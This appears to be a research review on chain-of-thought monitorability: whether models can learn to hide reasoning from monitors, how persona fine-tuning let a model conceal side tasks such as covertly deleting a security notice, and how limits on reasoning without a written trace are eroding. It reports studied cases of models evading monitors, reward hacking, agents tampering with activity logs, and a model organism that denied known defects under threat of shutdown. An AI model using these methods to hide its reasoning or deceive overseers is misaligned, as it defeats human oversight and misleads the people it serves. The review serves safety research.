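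Suppression, or avoiding a given word, is the closest of these skills to hiding. In one test, a monitor read the trace of a physics problem and had to identify the theorems the model had used. Models that were better at adding or restyling text tended to be easier to monitor, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74, while those that were better at suppression tended to be harder to monitor (−0.55). The evidence is weak because all twelve models had monitorability scores between 0.87 and 0.96, so small errors could change their order, and because other tests showed weaker or different patterns. In a test of moral judgement, for example, models that were better at any of the eight kinds of control tended to be easier to monitor. None of the tests included an instruction to evade a monitor.

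Examples also affected suppression and restyling differently. When the prompt for Qwen3-32B included a worked example of compliant reasoning on another question, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.53 for avoiding a word and from 0.13 to 0.59 for avoiding the first person. The same kind of example had no effect on its scores for using capitals or Spanish. This is consistent with a lack of examples limiting suppression and habit limiting restyling. But an example in a prompt may only clarify what the researcher wants, and the effect was inconsistent. In GLM-5.2, an example in the user's message lowered the score for avoiding a word from 0.49 to 0.23, while one placed as an earlier exchange in the conversation raised it to 0.73.

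The scarcity hypothesis is therefore weakest at explaining why models fail to restyle their traces. It is more plausible for suppression, but the suppression tests measure whether models can avoid particular words, which is much easier than solving a problem while keeping an idea hidden.

### No reward for control

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models ignore instructions when writing their reasoning traces because developers use large-scale RL to improve reasoning but give little attention to the traces. A model that ignores a user's instruction in its answer is likely to lose reward during training, but ignoring one in its trace does not reduce its reward.

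This would explain why the same instruction works in one place and not in the other. It also fits the fixed openings. If "Okay" leads to correct answers as often as any other opening, RL won't favor a different one.

But a lack of reward can't be the whole explanation. GLM-5.2 followed instructions in its traces far more often than OLMo, and DeepSeek-R1 always used the right language in *ReasonIF* but never wrote in capitals. We might expect models that all learned from rewards for correct answers to fail more uniformly. Differences in their training text, or in rewards that developers haven't described, could explain this variation.

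If habit and missing rewards are the main obstacles, they could disappear quickly. Even if a model began its reasoning compliantly only 0.1% of the time, this would happen often enough in a long training run for RL to reinforce it, provided compliance was rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning already improved control, and OpenAI found that RL can also improve it.

### Newer models and longer traces

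Models' control over their reasoning traces has already improved. Nishimura-Gasparian reports that GPT-5 scored 2.6%, GPT-5.1 6.0% and GPT-5.2 15.4% on CoTControl, a test suite similar to *ReasonIF*, and adds that OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why the scores had risen. The trend isn't uniform across developers. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Cheng (2026) wrote in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its trace than any current model, although it came out before CoTControl existed.

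The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 results are more relevant to hiding because they concern suppression. Taylor and colleagues tested models before release for this work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute told models to leave specified content out of their traces, and recent models did this better than earlier ones. They still struggled to keep the content out when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words.

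Both results could come from the same modest improvement. A model that slips in 0.1% of sentences has an 82% chance of getting through 200 sentences without a mistake, but only a 22% chance of getting through the roughly 1,500 sentences in a 30,000-word trace. To have an 82% chance on the longer trace, it would have to slip in only about one sentence in 7,500. This assumes that slips are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true, since a model that has slipped once may stop following the instruction.

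In Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, models lose control partway through their traces. One avoided the word "overlap" until the very end, and another began by alternating capital and lowercase letters but drifted back to normal writing. Models also complied less when they reasoned with more effort. Long traces therefore offer some protection that doesn't depend on a habitual opening. This protection applies only when a task needs a long trace and models slip often enough.

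The institute's finding applies only to models explicitly instructed to leave something out. 凤凰网 reports that the institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Testing models with such instructions might miss other changes in their reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. A shorter trace isn't necessarily misleading, but a controllability test would not count this change, because it measures only whether a model follows the instruction.

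## Learning control from data that contains no concealment

Models rarely follow instructions about their reasoning traces, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples makes them do so more often. None of the examples used in studies so far showed a model hiding anything. In the largest study, the model gained control of its trace and became much harder to monitor.

### A few hundred examples

After testing six open models, Kwon and colleagues ran a small training experiment on one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. They edited the model's own traces to fit an instruction, for example by deleting all the commas. After supervised fine-tuning on 238 examples, the model followed instructions in 27% of its traces, up from 11%. Its compliance with the instruction to use only capitals rose from zero to 35%. Another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44%.

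The share of questions the model answered correctly also fell, from 77% before the training to 73% after the first 238 examples and 68% after the rest. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The training and the test used the same six kinds of instruction, so the model may have learned those six formats and little about controlling its trace in general.

To test whether the gains carry over to other instructions, Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open models on *ReasonIF*'s instructions and then tested them on CoTControl's, which are mostly different. The AI evaluation organisation METR published the work. The training runs used about 950 examples, but most of the reported results come from the first checkpoint, after 240 examples. By then average compliance had risen from 2.9% to 8.8%. Those 240 examples contained 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, about as much text as one to three novels.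 Both sets of tests include instructions to use capitals, but leaving these out reduced the gain only from 5.9 percentage points to 5.0. On the forum LessWrong, abhayesian reported repeating the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance with unseen instructions rose from 1.6% to 13.9%.

Two of the skills that improved most, avoiding specified words and inserting specified sentences, are among the most similar to hiding reasoning. But some of the new compliance was of little use. When told to write "meow" between words, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B did so but stopped reasoning coherently. Even after fine-tuning, the two GPT-OSS models complied less when they reasoned with more effort.

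Nishimura-Gasparian argues that because the models received so little training, it probably brought out an ability they already had. This fits the idea that they had never been rewarded for using it. However, 8.8% is still low, and the experiment didn't measure whether the models became harder to monitor.

Control can rise even when the training has a different aim. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports CoTControl scores for a model trained to write shorter traces. Its compliance rose from 3.17% to 8.64%. A shorter trace has fewer chances to break a rule, so the paper adjusts for length, using an earlier finding that compliance falls roughly in proportion to length to the power 0.368. The median trace had shrunk from 681 tokens to 315, which gives:

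8.64% × (315 ÷ 681)^0.368 ≈ 6.5%

So compliance about doubled even after the adjustment. The exponent is an average from other models, so the adjusted figure is only approximate.

### Maths in 15,000 voices

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model with more control over its reasoning trace is also harder to monitor. Existing models had too little control for a good test, so the researchers trained a model organism with more control.

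The data started from 15,000 maths problems that GPT-OSS-20B had solved correctly with written reasoning. GPT-5.5 rewrote each reasoning trace in the voice of a different persona, such as "patiently skeptical Sherlock Holmes" or an actuary at a public library. The rewritten traces were supposed to keep the original reasoning and intermediate steps. No example showed a model evading a monitor, and no persona was malicious.

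After training on these examples, GPT-OSS-20B followed about 23% of CoTControl's instructions, none of which asked for a persona. As in METR's experiments, it improved most at avoiding words, controlling letter case and repeating given sentences. Its traces were shorter than before, but it still complied more often than the original model when Yong and colleagues compared traces of similar length. This advantage shrank as traces got longer.

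The number of examples was not the main reason for the gain. With only 1,000 persona examples, both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B followed more instructions than models trained on METR's 968 examples. Those comparisons mixed different training set-ups, but Yong and colleagues also ran one with the same maths questions and matched settings. Personas still worked better than a varied set of formatting changes, and the researchers don't know why. Perhaps thousands of different voices do more to break a model's habits than a few dozen formats, or perhaps writing in character requires the model to keep following an instruction throughout the trace.

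The first version of the model could hardly do difficult maths any more, scoring 1.33% on the 2025 AIME. Yong and colleagues then tried up to 500 combinations of training settings and raised the score to 43.33%, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Control rose slightly, from 21.85% to 23.24%. They chose the settings partly by how well the model followed instructions in its reasoning trace, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. But the first version had nearly as much control without this search, so choosing settings this way explains little of the result.

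### What the monitor missed

To test monitorability, Yong and colleagues gave the model two tasks in one prompt. The main task might be a maths problem, and the side task a small job on a computer, such as copying a line of text into a file. The monitor, GPT-5.5, received the main task and the reasoning trace, but not the side task. It classified whether the trace showed the model working on anything besides the main task. The researchers set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of traces from runs with no side task.

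The table shows average scores for only the runs in which the model completed the side task. The last column gives the corresponding detection rates, assuming the monitor cleared 95% of innocent traces.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction to hide the side task | g-mean² | Side tasks caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.94 | 99% |
| Persona-trained | No | 0.68 | 72% |
| Persona-trained | Yes | 0.22 | 23% |

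When it wasn't told to hide the side task, the model had no obvious reason to do so. The task was covert only in that the monitor didn't know about it. In one pair of transcripts, both versions of the model wrote a secret phrase into a file. The original model discussed the phrase in its trace, while the persona-trained model wrote a few short notes that never mentioned it. The omission looks more like a habit than an attempt to deceive.

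The persona-trained model's shorter traces gave the monitor less to read, but they don't fully explain the lower scores. On the side tasks, the gap between the two versions remained among traces of similar length. In separate tests, where the monitor had to tell whether a cue such as a hint had swayed the model's answer, shorter traces explained part of the gap. Even in those tests, a difference remained on science questions between traces of about 250 words.

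An instruction to hide the side task made little difference to the original model, as its low control would suggest. The same instruction lowered the persona-trained model's score by up to a further 0.40 on some of the shorter traces. In several of the tests with cues, the score fell almost to zero. The original model had scored close to 1 on one of these tests, which used stored facts about the user that could affect the model's advice.

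The persona-trained model was worse at maths, but it could still do the side tasks. When the main task was coding, the persona-trained and original models both completed 95–97% of the side tasks, with or without the instruction to hide. When the main task was maths, without that instruction, the persona-trained model completed 32% and the original 35%. Letting the monitor, GPT-5.5, reason for much longer didn't help much. On physics side tasks, it raised the score for one group of medium-length traces only from 0.53 to 0.56.

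It is less clear that greater control caused the fall in monitorability, because the training could have changed both separately. Van Deventer and colleagues found no consistent link between the two across twelve models without this kind of training. The rewritten traces were also often shorter than the originals, so the model may have learned to leave incidental remarks out of its reasoning, and a side task that takes a single command would be easy to leave out. Training another model on traces shortened by the same amount but with no personas could help check this. The role of control is clearer in the runs with an instruction to hide, since the same instruction barely affected the original model.

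Yong and colleagues also gave the model the opposite instruction, asking it to show its work on the side task or say what had influenced its answer. This generally improved monitorability. In the tests with cues, monitorability returned to about the original model's level on science questions and rose above it on another test, though it fell slightly on the test with stored facts about the user. The persona-trained model could therefore still write informative traces. But the requests named the kinds of things to disclose, which a developer looking for an unknown problem could not do. The model also had no reason to refuse, and Yong and colleagues caution that these results don't establish a reliable defence against a model that has one.

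### Harder side tasks and longer runs

The persona-trained model was much worse at hiding side tasks that needed written reasoning. Yong and colleagues tested this with physics questions, which the model had to answer alongside an unrelated science question. They had first asked the model each physics question 20 times with no reasoning trace. It never answered 75 of the questions correctly and answered another 50 correctly at least once.

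Without an instruction to hide its reasoning, the persona-trained model scored 0.16 below the original on questions it could sometimes answer directly, but only 0.07 below on questions that needed reasoning. The instruction lowered the score further when traces were short. In longer traces on the questions that needed reasoning, the monitor caught nearly everything.

The split between the two groups of questions is rough. A model that can answer a question directly 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and a single lucky answer would put a question in the other group. Both errors mix the groups, so the real difference between them is probably larger.

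Programming tasks gave a similar result. When the side task was a difficult problem from the competition site Codeforces, it was visible in the trace in nearly all cases, whatever the model's training or instructions. With problems from another hard coding test, the model managed to hide the side task mostly when the trace was short. These results are consistent with the model needing its trace as working memory.

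Yong and colleagues also gave the persona training to Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and tested it as an agent in 17 simulated workplaces, where each run involved many steps and a hidden side task. When the model had no instruction to hide, monitorability approached 1 in the longer runs. The instruction to hide lowered monitorability mainly in the shorter runs. The original Kimi-K2.6 was easy to monitor at every length observed, but most of its successful runs were long, which makes it hard to compare the two models on short runs, where the persona-trained model hid best.

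In one of these runs, the agent's main task was to tidy up a company's spam filters, and its side task was to make the system automatically delete a security notice. The persona-trained model, which was instructed to hide the side task, set up the deletion while writing only about spam in its trace, and the monitor gave the trace a suspicion score of 0.01 out of 1. The original model wrote in its trace about the deletion and the need to be subtle about it, and received the maximum score. But the monitor could see only the trace. A monitor that also read the agent's actions might well have noticed the deletion rule, which was plainly visible there.

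Long runs could be easier to monitor because they give the model more chances to slip, or because their side tasks need more planning. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If slips matter most, long runs will become harder to monitor as models slip less often, but if planning matters most, they will stay easier to monitor until models can do more of that planning without writing it down.

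### What this means for the scarcity hypothesis

GPT-OSS-20B and Kimi-K2.6 both became better at hiding a simple side task after fine-tuning on data that contained no examples of concealment. This counts against a strong version of the scarcity hypothesis, in which a model must see covert reasoning during fine-tuning before it can do any. The result is roughly what one would expect if models already have the ability but have not been trained to use it.

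Yong and colleagues' results show that practice at other kinds of control can be enough for some hiding. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because concealment demonstrations might teach hiding faster or better than the same number of persona examples. The study didn't compare the two.

The experiment also provides little evidence about where the ability came from. Both models were pretrained on a huge amount of text, and Yong and colleagues neither controlled nor measured what was in it. It could have included papers about monitoring, traces by other models or even demonstrations of concealment. Fine-tuning might have brought out a skill that the models had learned from such demonstrations, or the models might have combined more common skills. Nishimura-Gasparian's suggestion of a latent ability is compatible with either explanation.

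Separating these possibilities would mean pretraining two models, one on unfiltered text and one on the same text with demonstrations of concealment removed, then giving both the same persona training. If both hid side tasks equally well, pretraining demonstrations would not explain the ability. The test would be expensive because it would need models large enough to gain substantial control from fine-tuning. The filter would also have to recognise covert reasoning that looks innocent.

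Keeping demonstrations of concealment out of later fine-tuning would not by itself stop existing models from learning to hide simple side tasks, whatever their pretraining text contained.

Also, the hiding in the published transcripts consists of leaving things out. A shortage of examples is less likely to limit omission than disguise. A harder test would be a task that needs many written steps, which the model has to pass off as work on something else. The results on physics and Codeforces suggest that persona training doesn't enable a model to do this. They can't show whether the model lacks demonstrations, enough practice or a way of reasoning that no amount of text would teach.

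### The privacy case for control

Nishimura-Gasparian thinks leading developers are unlikely to fine-tune models directly for control over their traces. They could still do so for other reasons. Developers already train assistants to have a particular character, and Yong and colleagues warn against extending this training to the reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues see benefits in control, such as letting people read the reasoning in their own language or have a program check each step.

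Privacy is perhaps the strongest reason. An AI agent that books a restaurant may have access to a person's address, phone number and calendar but need only some of this. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues) found that models working as personal agents often repeat sensitive data in their reasoning traces. The data can then end up in an answer by accident, or an outsider can extract it.

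In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed training models to follow instructions when writing their reasoning traces, so that they would also follow instructions to keep private data out of those traces. They fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, including school maths solutions rewritten in a particular format or a character's voice. This made the models worse at following instructions in their final answers, so Puerto and colleagues used one set of added weights for the trace and another for the answer.

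They tested privacy in two ways. In one test, the model had to protect a secret and its password. In the other, it had to answer real users' messages without repeating the personal details in them. The table shows each model's privacy scores out of 100 and the percentage of problems it solved on a separate maths test, before and after training.

| Model | Privacy, passwords | Privacy, user messages | Maths accuracy |
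|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42 → 23 | 35 → 43 | 28 → 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41 → 54 | 46 → 67 | 41 → 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41 → 85 | 52 → 66 | 41 → 23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41 → 93 | 56 → 88 | 45 → 28 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 27 → 52 | 40 → 74 | 35 → 20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 → 90 | 48 → 77 | 41 → 26 |

Average privacy rose by about 22 points on each test, but the smallest model became much worse at protecting passwords. Every model also lost a large part of its maths accuracy, which fell from 38% to 22% on average. Puerto and colleagues used few examples and compressed versions of the models, so the loss may be smaller in larger training runs, as they hope. On the password test, Qwen3 14B became both more private and more useful. It correctly revealed the secret to users with the password 83% of the time, up from 73%.

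Keeping a password out of a trace is close to the skill a model would need to keep a side task out of it. Puerto and colleagues acknowledge the concern that training on traces could lead models to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. They reply that they only want to remove the disclosure of private data, which a program can detect exactly by searching for the text. A search would miss a password that the model described without quoting. More importantly, the reply covers only whether the model can hide a privacy leak, while the persona study suggests that control learned for one purpose can help a model hide something unrelated. Yong and colleagues found that their persona examples gave models more control than Puerto and colleagues' training did, but they didn't test whether the privacy training made models harder to monitor.

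A program can also protect private data, without giving the model more control, by replacing the data in the trace with placeholders before the model writes its answer. Puerto and colleagues took this method from Green and colleagues, and it scored at least 92 for privacy on the password test with all six models. Five of the six became less useful, by about 5 to 11 points, because they needed the hidden information to do the task. With user messages, where the private details mattered less, usefulness hardly changed. If the program can recognise what is private, the developer could have both privacy and monitoring, because a monitor inside its own systems could read the original trace before the program altered it.

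## Tasks that cannot be done without written reasoning

The persona-trained model could keep a small file-writing job out of its reasoning trace, but not a hard programming problem, which probably took more reasoning than the model could do without writing any of it down. The need to write down reasoning on hard tasks is the strongest alternative explanation to the scarcity hypothesis, but the limit it places on hiding is changing quickly.

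### A sum with five steps

Suppose a model has to start with 3, add 4, multiply by 6, subtract 5, double the result and add 9. The running totals are 7, 42, 37, 74 and 83, and each depends on the one before. If the model has 60 layers and uses 15 for each step, one pass through the layers gets it to 74, with no layers left for the last addition. If it writes down 37 after the third step, the next pass starts at the bottom layer with 37 as an input, and the last two steps need only 30 layers.

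A model can do five unrelated calculations, such as 3 + 4 and 6 × 2, in parallel in the same layers. Serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of an earlier one, is harder because the steps need successive layers, and the model can run out of them.

Real models don't divide up their layers so neatly, and the number of steps a problem takes depends on the method. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but a model that uses the shortcut only has to compute 100 × 101 ÷ 2 = 5,050.

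In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument precise by defining a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as a written trace. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does the same for other neural networks. A model needs a written trace for any computation longer than its bound. It may also need one for a shorter computation, because it may not have learned to use its layers to do that computation internally.

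### How monitors did in 2025

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that monitoring worked better when a model needed its written reasoning. In one test, two Gemini models had to solve difficult science questions while disguising their reasoning as work on a different subject. On questions that needed written steps, neither model could evade the monitor without losing considerable accuracy. Other researchers repeated the test with Claude and GPT-4o models and got similar results. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small monitor, rated disguised reasoning as more suspicious than ordinary reasoning about 82% of the time.

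In these tests, the models reasoned in their ordinary answers, with reasoning mode switched off. This makes the result more convincing, since models control their answers much better than their reasoning traces. When researchers repeating the test switched reasoning mode on, the monitor caught the models nearly every time, because they began their traces by stating the plan to disguise their reasoning. This shows that the models controlled their traces poorly, but it doesn't show that the task required them to reveal their reasoning. A model with better control could avoid stating the plan.

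A shortage of examples could also help explain this result. The models had to write their steps down to do the task, but that doesn't explain why they disguised them so badly. If human text contains few examples of disguised reasoning, the models may not have learned how to do it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) varied how much a model needed its written reasoning. It built on tests by Anthropic in which a model received a question and a clue to the answer, and often used the clue without mentioning it. METR tried three of Anthropic's clues and found that the models could understand all of them without written reasoning. One was code that plainly showed the correct answer was A.

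METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the model had to find a brainteaser about a piece of pasta in an email exchange, solve it and add 4. The questions were maths problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. METR also measured the probability each model gave to a clue's solution without a reasoning trace, and counted the clue as needing a trace if that probability was 1% or less.

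Models used clues of this kind in 21,272 traces. METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using it, and these may have been labelling mistakes. Models often didn't admit to using clues, including complex ones, but they did write out the steps. METR illustrates this with an invented trace in which the model claims to have seen some numbers in a dream, then does the clue's arithmetic in full. The model lies about where the numbers came from, but a monitor can still follow the calculation.

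METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. The o3 model detected 99.3% of cases where a model had used a clue and correctly judged 96.2% of the honest solutions to be honest. The product of these two rates, called g-mean², is about 0.955.

The monitor still caught about 99% of cases when the model could understand the clue without a trace, so the need for written reasoning explains less of this success than it might seem to. This is probably because a model that can't solve a problem can't write a real solution, so the correct answer appears in its trace without a proper derivation. Many kinds of misbehaviour would leave no such gap. For example, a model that secretly did a worse job on purpose would not have to produce an answer it couldn't justify.

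METR also had to use what it called a rather unnatural prompt, because models otherwise tended to ignore the clues. It acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. The results did hold up when METR made modest attempts to get the models to obfuscate their reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested a wider range of tasks, found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. The necessity explanation predicts this, but slips could also explain it, as with the persona-trained agent's longer runs.

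### From six minutes to forty

Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model. A clue that Claude Opus 4 could not solve without written reasoning in 2025 may be easy for a newer model. Researchers track this change by asking models to solve problems without writing any steps, then describing the hardest problems each model can solve by how long a person would need for them. Gould and colleagues estimated in 2026 that this length of time roughly doubles each year.

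The latest results come from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release model tests, which it discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition maths problems without writing down any working, including problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that the institute tested had reached an estimated 6 minutes or so at most.

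An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is about 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the rate Gould and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough because the tasks may differ. Even at one doubling a year, 40 minutes would become eight hours in about three and a half years. Another jump as large as Astra's would raise 40 minutes to almost four and a half hours.

But a student's time is a poor measure of serial reasoning. The student may spend most of the 40 minutes on ideas that don't work, while a model that finds the right idea immediately might need only a few steps. Competition problems also tend to resemble earlier ones, so models may have learned more shortcuts for them than for tasks like planning a covert action in an unfamiliar computer system. Astra's result therefore doesn't show that it could do 40 minutes' worth of sabotage planning without written reasoning. It does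 mean that the 2025 tests are a poor guide to which tasks current models need written reasoning for.

### Better prediction

OpenAI's November 2026 study identified two things that improve reasoning without a trace: lower perplexity and some changes to a model's architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the actual next token)

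If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI measured perplexity in base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from OpenAI and elsewhere and also reported a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a trace.

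One plausible explanation is that a model that predicts text better has learned more shortcuts, so it gets through more of a problem in the same number of layers. This has some support from Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026), which found that the depth of open models has not grown much in recent years. If closed models have followed the same pattern, most of the yearly improvement must have come from using the available depth better.

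This makes the limit hard to preserve, because pretraining aims entirely at better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a predictor on a very large body of data as the source of the intelligence that other methods mostly use. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit on how low perplexity may go might also slow the growth of reasoning without a written trace, though it would probably greatly reduce the models' other abilities.

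OpenAI's published perplexity figures suggest that progress may be less steady than one doubling a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If perplexity were the main cause, OpenAI's models should have gained little ability to solve problems without written reasoning in the first period and a lot in the second. That would fit the sudden jump to 40 minutes. But OpenAI measured perplexity on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

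### More depth

Changes to the architecture can raise the limit itself. Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for the opaque serial depth of a standard Transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and text length is how many tokens it can take in. Depth is the number of basic operations that must happen one after another, where each operation combines two numbers into one. The logarithms, each rounded up to a whole number, appear because a computer can add up many numbers in pairs. Eight numbers take three rounds of addition and sixteen take four, so making a model wider adds little depth.

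A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The table shows how various changes would affect this depth.

| Change | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Twice the text length | 5,220 |
| Twice the width | 5,400 |
| Twice as many layers | 10,320 |
| All 60 layers run four times for each token | 20,640 |
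| 100 steps of reasoning in raw numbers instead of words | 516,000 |

The last two rows cover designs that extend the standard one. A looped Transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers back into the bottom layer, whereas a standard model feeds back a written word. In the five-step sum, either design would let the model pass 37 or 74 back to earlier layers without writing it down.

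Redwood Research found no open reasoning model with a written trace and a depth above 17,000, and said it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that depth. It thinks even doubling depth through looping would match years of ordinary scaling.

Astra may already have such a design. draganover cites a press report that it is a looped Transformer. Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Better prediction could also have contributed, and nobody outside OpenAI has separated the two effects.

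Depth is only a rough guide to what a monitor will miss. Redwood Research's version of the measure counts written words as readable if the model first learned them from ordinary text, code or similar material, even if later training has made the trace hard to understand. The measure therefore indicates how much reasoning must be written, but not whether anyone could follow it.

### What scarcity can still prevent

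A model that can solve a problem without writing down any steps has no written reasoning to disguise, so it doesn't need examples of hidden reasoning to learn from. The rarity of such examples in training text therefore doesn't prevent this kind of hidden reasoning, and removing them wouldn't either. Better pretraining, even on entirely innocent text, would let models solve more problems this way.

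To hide its reasoning, a model has to leave out reasoning that it could have written, and models still tend to think out loud. 凤凰网 reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken monitoring, but that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. This tendency may be weakening. According to the same report, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was significantly less monitorable than before, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors.

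A shortage of examples could still limit how well models hide their reasoning on tasks that are too long to do without writing out the steps. On these tasks, a model can only hide its steps by making them look like something else, and human text contains few examples of this. Any protection the shortage provides is therefore limited to tasks that require written reasoning, and it covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without writing.

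The UK AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal. For some time yet, a model would probably need written reasoning to carry out a multi-day plan to take over a company's servers. But deciding not to mention a known bug in a code review takes hardly any reasoning, and models could probably have done that in 2025 without writing any down.

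## New training text: writing about monitors and traces written by models

The scarcity hypothesis is a claim about what training text contains, which keeps changing. Writing about how developers monitor AI models has become much more common in recent years, and so have reasoning traces written by models. The writing about monitors mostly describes hidden reasoning without showing any, but a trace can itself be an example of it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

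### Acting on a description

A model can act on something it learned from training documents even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of invented news articles which say that an assistant called Marlow always answers in rhyme, though none quotes a rhyme. The model learns to associate Marlow with rhyming. If a developer then tells the model that it is Marlow and a user asks about the weather, the model may answer in rhyme.

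The model could already rhyme, so the articles affect only when it rhymes. Similarly, if a model starts to hide its reasoning after training on descriptions of monitors, it probably already had the necessary skills or could build them from others it had. Descriptions are a poor way to teach a model a skill it lacks. For example, Sharma and colleagues' weaker coding agents barely improved when given a written description of the best method.

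Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested out-of-context reasoning on reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They used a model to write two sets of documents about Anthropic's Claude models. In one set, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. Neither set contains an example of the hacking. The largest model in their main series hacked 4.7% of test tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. The corresponding rates for Haiku, a separate model, were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%.

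The documents also changed what the models wrote in their scratchpads, which Hu and colleagues had told them were hidden from oversight. In the largest model, the share of responses that reasoned about how to get reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the first set, and from 0.5% to 2.2% after training on the second. The second increase is probably because some of those documents explain that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. A document can therefore make a model's scratchpad discuss a subject more, even when the document describes the model as well behaved.

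These effects took a lot of text. The two sets of documents contained 150 million and 92 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million. More realistic training afterwards removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deception and tampering with the code that grades an answer, and weakened the other effects. But the documents' influence could return with further training. In another experiment, some models hardly ever reasoned about reward after supervised fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues then used RL that encouraged hacking, the models that had earlier trained on the first set of documents began to seek reward much more often than the others.

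In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text from the start of pretraining. They trained four versions of a fairly small model on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added about 1% of invented documents to the ordinary text. In one version's documents, AI systems behave badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behave well.

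In each of 4,174 scenarios, each model then chose between two actions, one of which went against what its developers or users would want. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
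| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model's choices noticeably worse. But the extra documents about bad behaviour made it more common only in the situations they described, so each new article about hidden reasoning won't necessarily make models more likely to hide theirs everywhere. After the usual later training, the model trained on these extra documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the earlier training text contained a lot about it.

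Both experiments measure propensity. A model needs little skill to pick the worse of two written options. Hiding a reason in a trace takes more skill, so these results can't show whether descriptions are enough to teach it.

### A model that learned about its monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable* provides a more direct test, using a model organism that the researchers rebuilt from another group's published documents with GPT-OSS-120B. The model plays a customer-support agent with access to internal engineering data at an invented company, NovaTech. A customer asks whether the company knows of a defect. If the data confirm the defect, the honest answer is "yes".

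The model first learned to conceal product defects by training on synthetic documents. It then trained on documents about a monitor that checks reasoning traces for concealment, and about the threat of shutdown if the monitor finds any. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and training applied no RL to the traces.

The researchers then ran the model four times on each of 200 new scenarios, 107 of which involved a real defect. The original GPT-OSS-120B disclosed the defect in 98.8% of the runs that involved one and denied it in 0.7%. After both stages of training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of these runs, disclosed it in 17.3% and gave no straight answer in the rest. In about 92% of the scenarios with a defect, it falsely denied the defect in at least one of the four runs.

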